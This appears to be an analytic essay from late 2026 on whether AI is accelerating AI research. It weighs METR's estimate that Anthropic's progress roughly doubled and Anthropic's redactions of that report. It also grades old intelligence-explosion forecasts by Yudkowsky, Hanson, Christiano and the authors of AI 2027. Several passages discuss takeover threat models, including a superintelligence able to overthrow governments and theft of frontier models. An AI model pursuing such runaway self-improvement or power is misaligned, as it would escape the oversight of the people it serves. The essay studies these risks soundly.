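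The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Anyone building such an index has to decide how much harder one benchmark task is than another, and difficulty has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than assumed, recent models have improved less than their scores suggest. When METR tried different assumptions about the spread of difficulty, its estimates of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Chalmers faced the same problem sixteen years earlier, when he needed a scale for intelligence.

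The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the lower figure less reliable. METR did not settle which was right, so 1.4 deserves about as much attention as the 1.9 in the headlines.

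#### One jump or a lasting change

A single unusually good model can make a short trend look steep. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated its trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above it. A one-time jump of 5.8 points on top of the usual 13.6 would bring a year's gain to 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the usual amount, without any lasting change in the rate.

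Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested such an explanation at the time. Mythos Preview seemed to be a larger class of model than its predecessors, so Anthropic might have spent more computing power on it than the trend implied. If so, progress could slow again once computing power returned to its trend. The essay also said that Anthropic's internal benchmarks might make its own models look better than they were.

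The three unreleased models continued to improve at the faster rate, which makes it more likely that the change is lasting. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of improvement before and after. Adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9. People outside the company can't repeat this part of the analysis because they don't have the models or most of their scores.

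### Why progress got faster

METR's staff had reason to be surprised by a large acceleration. AI progress has depended heavily on growing computing power, and returns to other kinds of research effort usually diminish, so something other than computing power would have had to grow a lot for the overall pace to double. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected such an acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

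METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Anthropic was using more compute, but its use had grown every year, and growth at the same rate as before should bring progress at the same rate as before.

Hiring may also have contributed to the acceleration, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but its best guess for October 2026 was that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

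That 80% applies to the extra speed, not to Anthropic's research as a whole. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 1-unit increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). If research really sped up only 1.4 times and AI's share of the increase was the same, AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast. Both numbers are far below the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls.

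In an interview that helps explain the difference, a researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Suppose an idea took two days to program and two days to run and interpret. If AI cuts the programming to an hour or two, the researcher programs about ten times as fast, but each idea still takes a little over two days. Many of the additional ideas will also fail, since people presumably tried their most promising ones first.

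METR's 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure. Earlier evidence is another reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with other models. On three measures, the best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as fast, while a fourth showed no acceleration. Around the same time, companies had started using more reinforcement learning and spending more computing power on each answer. A change of method can therefore speed up measured progress without AI doing much of the research, and similar changes could explain part of what METR saw in late 2025.

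#### How much AI did by itself

AI sped up Anthropic's research mostly by helping people. METR found some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. But AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

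This fits the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents could do the engineering but failed at the research. It also means that Anthropic's loop still passed through its employees in October 2026. A doubled pace doesn't show whether r is above 1, because companies were still adding people and chips. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

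#### Tasks with clear answers

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result somebody can grade. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, and companies have become very good at training models on them. It is uncertain how far the faster progress extends to running a project, judging a research direction or doing most other jobs.

METR said it might have overestimated the acceleration because it relied on tasks that a computer can check, because it underrated causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 had been unusually slow. The estimate might also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, AI was still taking over more research tasks, or AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

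Revenue could be a check on those effects, since customers have no reason to pay for benchmark scores, but the revenue figures don't confirm METR's result. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth sped up.

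### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR accepted the terms but warned that readers would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

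McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He called them a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, because the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. This argument is reasonable, but it would also be convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. Readers can check METR's reasoning about the AECI scores, but hardly anything behind the 80% figure or the discussion of bottlenecks.

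How much to rely on METR depends partly on who pays it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. For this assessment, Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Taking no payment removes the most direct conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work, so Anthropic could refuse access next time if it disliked the result.

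On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have closer access, similar to an employee's. This arrangement is separate from the eleven-week assessment, which had begun earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices and company hardware, and that Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto their findings. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Reuters also cites experts who worry that the companies still choose their own reviewers.

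### Anthropic's changing estimate

Anthropic had been more cautious than METR in public. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident of this than before because its models had become too good for its most concrete tests to measure further gains.

A private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure was above 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

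In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. thezvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times from that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic and METR disagree less than they appear to, in part because METR's analysis included newer models, one of which did not finish training until September or October. They also partly answered different questions. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the pace in 2026 with the pace before October 2025. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it made research only 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, so models can improve twice as fast as before even if AI has less than doubled the speed of research.

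The difference matters in practice because Anthropic has set a threshold near this point. Rodriguez describes the threshold as AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development. In August it said it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought from her own reading that Anthropic had crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration".

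McCandlish replied the day METR published its assessment. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its thresholds.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. To strengthen security and alignment first, Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60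 to 90 days.

The 14-day rule would interrupt the loop when a new model begins to help with the next one. Two weeks is about 8% of a six-month generation but nearly half of a one-month generation, so the rule would matter much more if generations became shorter. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Outsiders also cannot confirm the length of the delay, because nobody outside the company had seen the original November date.

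## Which early predictions came true

In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post predicting the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly all of it right. The essay also lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never arrived. The first two are errors of timing, so someone scoring only his general picture might not count them. Vague predictions are easy to count as hits in hindsight, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, was hardly a neutral judge because he co-wrote Kokotajlo's next forecast.

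Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast scenario, in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027.

Few of the earlier arguments included dates or numbers. The table scores the most definite claims as of late November 2026. "Undecided" means the events that would test a claim haven't happened yet.

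| Prediction | Who made it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Good, 1965 | Nobody did | Wrong |
| The means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023, and its arrival after 2030 would be a surprise | Vinge, 1993 | Nobody had built one by 2023 | Wrong on 2023, undecided on 2030 |
| AI would take off by rewriting its own source code | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Companies train new models, with AI doing more and more of the work | Wrong |
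| AI would improve AI by automating research tasks, without a single self-improving agent | Drexler, 2019 | This describes the leading companies fairly well | Right |
| A midsize computer cluster might be enough | Yudkowsky, 2008 | The leading models needed enormous data centres | Wrong |
| Copies of human brains would start the acceleration | Hanson, 2008 | Language models started it | Wrong |
| AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts | Hanson, 2008 | Models learn from a huge amount of human writing, but through a few general methods | Mixed |
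| Several projects would stay close together | Hanson, 2008 | The top US companies were 0–2 months apart in early 2026 | Right so far |
| One project would leave the rest behind during an explosion | Yudkowsky, 2008 | No explosion has happened | Undecided |
| Mediocre AI researchers would come before great ones and already speed up research | Christiano, 2018 | They did | Right |
| World output would double in four years before it doubled in one | Christiano, 2018 | It has done neither | Undecided |
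| AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Christiano, under 8%; Yudkowsky, over 16% | AI systems reached gold level in July 2025 | Mixed; Yudkowsky was closer |
| AI would advance at the pace described in *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Slower on most measures, possibly faster on one | Mixed |
| The explosion would take weeks or hours | Yudkowsky, 2008 | No explosion has happened | Undecided |
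| Diminishing returns or bottlenecks would prevent a runaway | Chollet, 2017; Thorstad | Progress has sped up, but people and chips are still increasing too | Undecided |

### How the work is done and what it costs

Existing programs that edit themselves mostly rewrite the scaffold around a language model and leave the model unchanged. The larger gains come from companies that use one model to help build the next. Drexler described this much better than Yudkowsky had, though he wrote eleven years later, when deep learning had already succeeded.

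Yudkowsky had also thought that an AI might have an unusual gift for programming, since humans have no part of the brain specialised for code. In 2022 Christiano pointed out that the AI systems then writing code had learned to program much as people do, with the same tools. He expected them to reach human level at programming at about the same time as at other work. He was right about how they learned, but their programming has since pulled ahead of their other work. In early 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* judged that AI was helping a lot with coding and less with the rest of AI research. This is likely because a computer can check whether code works, rather than because of the gift Yudkowsky had in mind.

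The hardware forecasts are harder to score than they look in the table. A reader's comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of two older forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and according to the review, the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, software would become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, for which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

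People were right to expect that AI would need industrial amounts of computing power and that better algorithms would matter enormously. Yudkowsky was wrong about who could build the first powerful systems, but his view that the right program could do far more with the same hardware has held up much better.

### How close the rivals are

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the real gap between the top US companies was only zero to two months. By August the group put the best Chinese models about seven months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the six months in the scenario.

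AI Futures Project estimated that the leading score on this index was rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, two months of progress is 2.5 points and seven months is almost nine. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend on the company's own version of the index. A single unusually good model can therefore change which American company is ahead, but it probably can't close the gap with China. One reader of the grading doubted there was a leader at all, because each company is ahead in different areas.

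Released models can also give a misleading picture of which company is ahead. Anthropic started using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. When rivals are less than two months apart, a delay that long can make the leading company appear to be behind. Outsiders can't reliably correct for this because they don't know what each company is using internally.

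Hanson's prediction has held up so far, but Yudkowsky's was about a later stage, when one project improves faster than the others can copy it. If one company progresses twice as fast as another, its lead grows each year by as much as the slower company progresses in that year. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled makes such a difference easier to imagine. But METR studied only Anthropic closely, so its report doesn't show whether the gap between companies is growing.

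Hanson expected ideas to leak through imitation and trade, but they could also be stolen. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano worries that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees by mid-2026, which the forecasters counted as a miss. If security stays this poor, a company with a large research lead could lose it very quickly.

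### The olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect the first, and thought the second would happen only after people had faced the dangers of powerful AI. They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six problems over two days.

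Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the forecasts, which came from their online discussion in November 2021:

- **Gold medal:** An AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 olympiad, under the time limits and other conditions of an existing public challenge. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.
- **Hardest problem:** An AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests. Christiano gave this less than 4%, and Yudkowsky gave no number. The hardest problem was normally number 6. It would be number 3 instead if number 6 was geometry, or if number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra.

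The public challenge also required the AI to be open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought this might disqualify a system that was good enough, so he said his forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

Christiano worked out beforehand how much credit he and Yudkowsky would each deserve. Yudkowsky had put the probability of a gold medal at 16% and Christiano had put it at 8%, so Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, if it happened. Otherwise, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. For someone who had trusted both men equally, a gold medal would raise the probability that Yudkowsky's view was the better one from 50% to 67%, while the lack of one would raise the probability for Christiano's view to about 52%.

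In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold level on the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the model had worked through two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and had written its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google also reached gold level.

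The forecasters still had to agree on what they had predicted, because they had sometimes given the deadline as the end of 2025 and sometimes said the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped the market would use the second version, which was more precise. Some readers at first doubted that OpenAI's result met the terms, but the market eventually resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

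Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held, partly because of how he defined "hardest". The OpenAI and Google systems solved five problems in 2025 but failed on number 6. A Google DeepMind system had solved number 6 in 2024, but that year number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, so number 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. The system hadn't solved number 3.

#### How little it settles

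Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he explained why the bet would do little to settle their main disagreement. Few companies had invested much in proving theorems, so a sudden success there wouldn't show that progress could jump in a field where many companies were already competing. He had also never worked on theorem proving, and his number was mostly intuition.

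A reader objected that a full bit was far too much credit, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16% or more, which still left up to an 84% chance that it wouldn't happen. Another reader had said 30%, and a third thought most people in deep learning would give a number above 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast on this question was better than Christiano's but perhaps no better than an ordinary machine learning researcher's.

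The AI's method was arguably more informative than its medal. A former competitor who had helped judge a similar contest expected that an AI could get close to gold by combining a geometry solver with other specialised tools. He thought such a system might score 35 points out of 42 in a favourable year without coming close to solving the hardest problem. OpenAI said it had instead used a general method that wasn't designed for olympiad problems. That is some evidence against Hanson's expectation of many specialised parts, although Hanson wasn't part of the bet. After the market resolved, one reader admitted losing track of the two men's underlying disagreement.

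### How *AI 2027* has fared

The title of *AI 2027* makes the forecast look more definite than it was. In a later note, its authors explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had accepted that a more detailed story is more useful to examine but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

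The authors therefore graded the pace. If something that should have taken ten months took twenty, reality was moving at 50% of the scenario's speed. In February 2026 they reported these results for 2025:

- **Coding tests:** They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annual rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
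- **Valuation:** Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached this in June.
- **Length of coding tasks:** Progress was at 104% of the predicted pace according to one version of their model, but 66% according to the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- **Help with AI research:** This was well behind. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the authors said the low score came mostly from a change of mind about how much AI had been helping at the start, and much less from how fast its help had grown.

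Overall, they put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so they preferred to average by category. At 65%, a takeoff to superintelligence that ran from January to December 2027 in the scenario would run from around December 2027 to around May 2029. January 2027, for example, is 21 months after the scenario's publication, and 21/0.65 is about 32 months.

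In August the authors raised their estimate to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the very inaccurate ones for mid-2025 coding scores. They judged the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate. As far as they knew, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects. A survey had also shown no rise in public attention to AI, and they called their prediction of one their biggest error.

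The authors also found many of their descriptions accurate, but some were easy to get right. For example, the scenario says that companies would "frequently" update their models. One reader took this to mean every day or week, a much bolder claim, and gave the prediction a B or B-minus.

#### The reversal in November

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project kept pushing back their dates for powerful AI during 2025, then began to bring them forward. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

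METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. All of them now thought that by the end of 2027 a company would probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's previous median for this had been about 2030.

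The 1.7 figure is ahead of schedule, even though the scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026, because 1.7 measures the speedup in all AI progress, including the part that comes from additional computing power. If software research and additional computing power each contribute half of AI progress, making software research 1.9 times as fast makes total progress only 1.45 times as fast. For total progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast.

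The new forecast depends heavily on METR's report, which relied partly on judgment and on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted. *Quickly, There's No Time* also expects rapid progress, but it puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50% and says some people are overreacting. The methods Lifland and colleagues used gave different dates, ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

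Other evidence suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that the tasks it could complete were much shorter than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests would suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Real work is messier than a test, so AI could be improving quickly on METR's kind of task and more slowly on everything else. But Naam's data come from different companies than METR's, and he notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures.

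### Which of the sceptics' limits still hold

The strongest sceptical view, that AI would not contribute to AI research at all, is no longer tenable. Hanson's 2017 estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress also looks poor, though he could still say that nobody has built it.

Other predicted limits are harder to judge because they are loosely worded. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully" self-improving by the end of 2027. METR's estimate already makes this doubtful, but a strict reader could say that improvement isn't meaningful until AI can do it without people.

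Some believers made clearer predictions and got them wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. In late November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. If the proof stands, the forecaster named the wrong company and was about eleven months too early, but his failed prediction was not evidence of a lasting limit on AI.

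Forecasters have also erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey about 2025 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% at the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that the overestimated benchmark scores give forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next.

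Two of the more specific limits still hold, at least in part:

- **Research judgment:** In the experiments and interviews of 2026, AI could do the engineering but struggled to choose a good direction. Early results from P-Zero Research, which AI Futures Project cites, suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at judging research ideas when somebody can verify the answer. Questions without a clear answer remain largely untested.
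- **Learning on the job:** In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He thinks it is a mistake to look at a system like GPT-6 and assume it can do all office work. He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030.

### What the debaters concluded

Yudkowsky had counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view, but he had pictured a small, well-understood program, and his colleague Soares conceded in 2022 that deep learning did not fit that picture. Soares also said that the two of them had probably confused the point at which a mind can improve itself with whatever threshold humans had crossed and chimpanzees hadn't. Crossing the second, he said, might make an AI dangerous without any self-improvement. He thought self-improvement would be harder to start in a huge,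 opaque neural network and might not matter until after the most dangerous period. Four years later, AI companies were using such networks to speed up their research, so he may have given up too much of the original argument.

Hanson stood by his objections in 2014 and again in 2017. Christiano defended him in 2022, pointing out that Hanson had never denied that AI would eventually improve itself very quickly. Hanson had expected brain emulations first and, a few years later, AI that doubled its own productivity within weeks. Soares replied that it matters which comes first. Language models have since arrived without emulations, contrary to the order Hanson expected. His economic arguments about copying and competition, which don't depend on emulations, have proved more accurate.

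In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that, unless developers slow down, there is a one-in-three chance that within a year there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. In three lectures the same month (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he argued that AI would soon automate AI research, as it had already begun to automate mathematics. He has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

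Christiano never thought that gradual meant slow, so this is not necessarily a victory for Yudkowsky. thezvi (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the picture is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. The timing is a problem for Christiano's 2018 forecast because the world economy is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year that a four-year doubling requires. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and output then doubles within a year, he will have been right that mediocre AI researchers come first but wrong about the economic test he chose for that claim.

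### After full automation

Nobody has yet observed an AI research process that runs without people, and nearly all the undecided rows in the table depend on how one would behave. The doubling at Anthropic happened while employees chose the research directions and the company kept adding staff and chips, so it isn't evidence of whether progress would keep accelerating without them, whether the leader would pull away, or whether the process would take hours or decades. Yudkowsky had warned in 2021 that his more confident claims were about a later stage than the one Christiano wanted to bet on, which makes his view harder to refute or confirm with today's evidence.

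The next forecasts to come due are about when that stage begins. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives it about 20%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given it at least 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did, making it slightly stronger evidence than the olympiad bet. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
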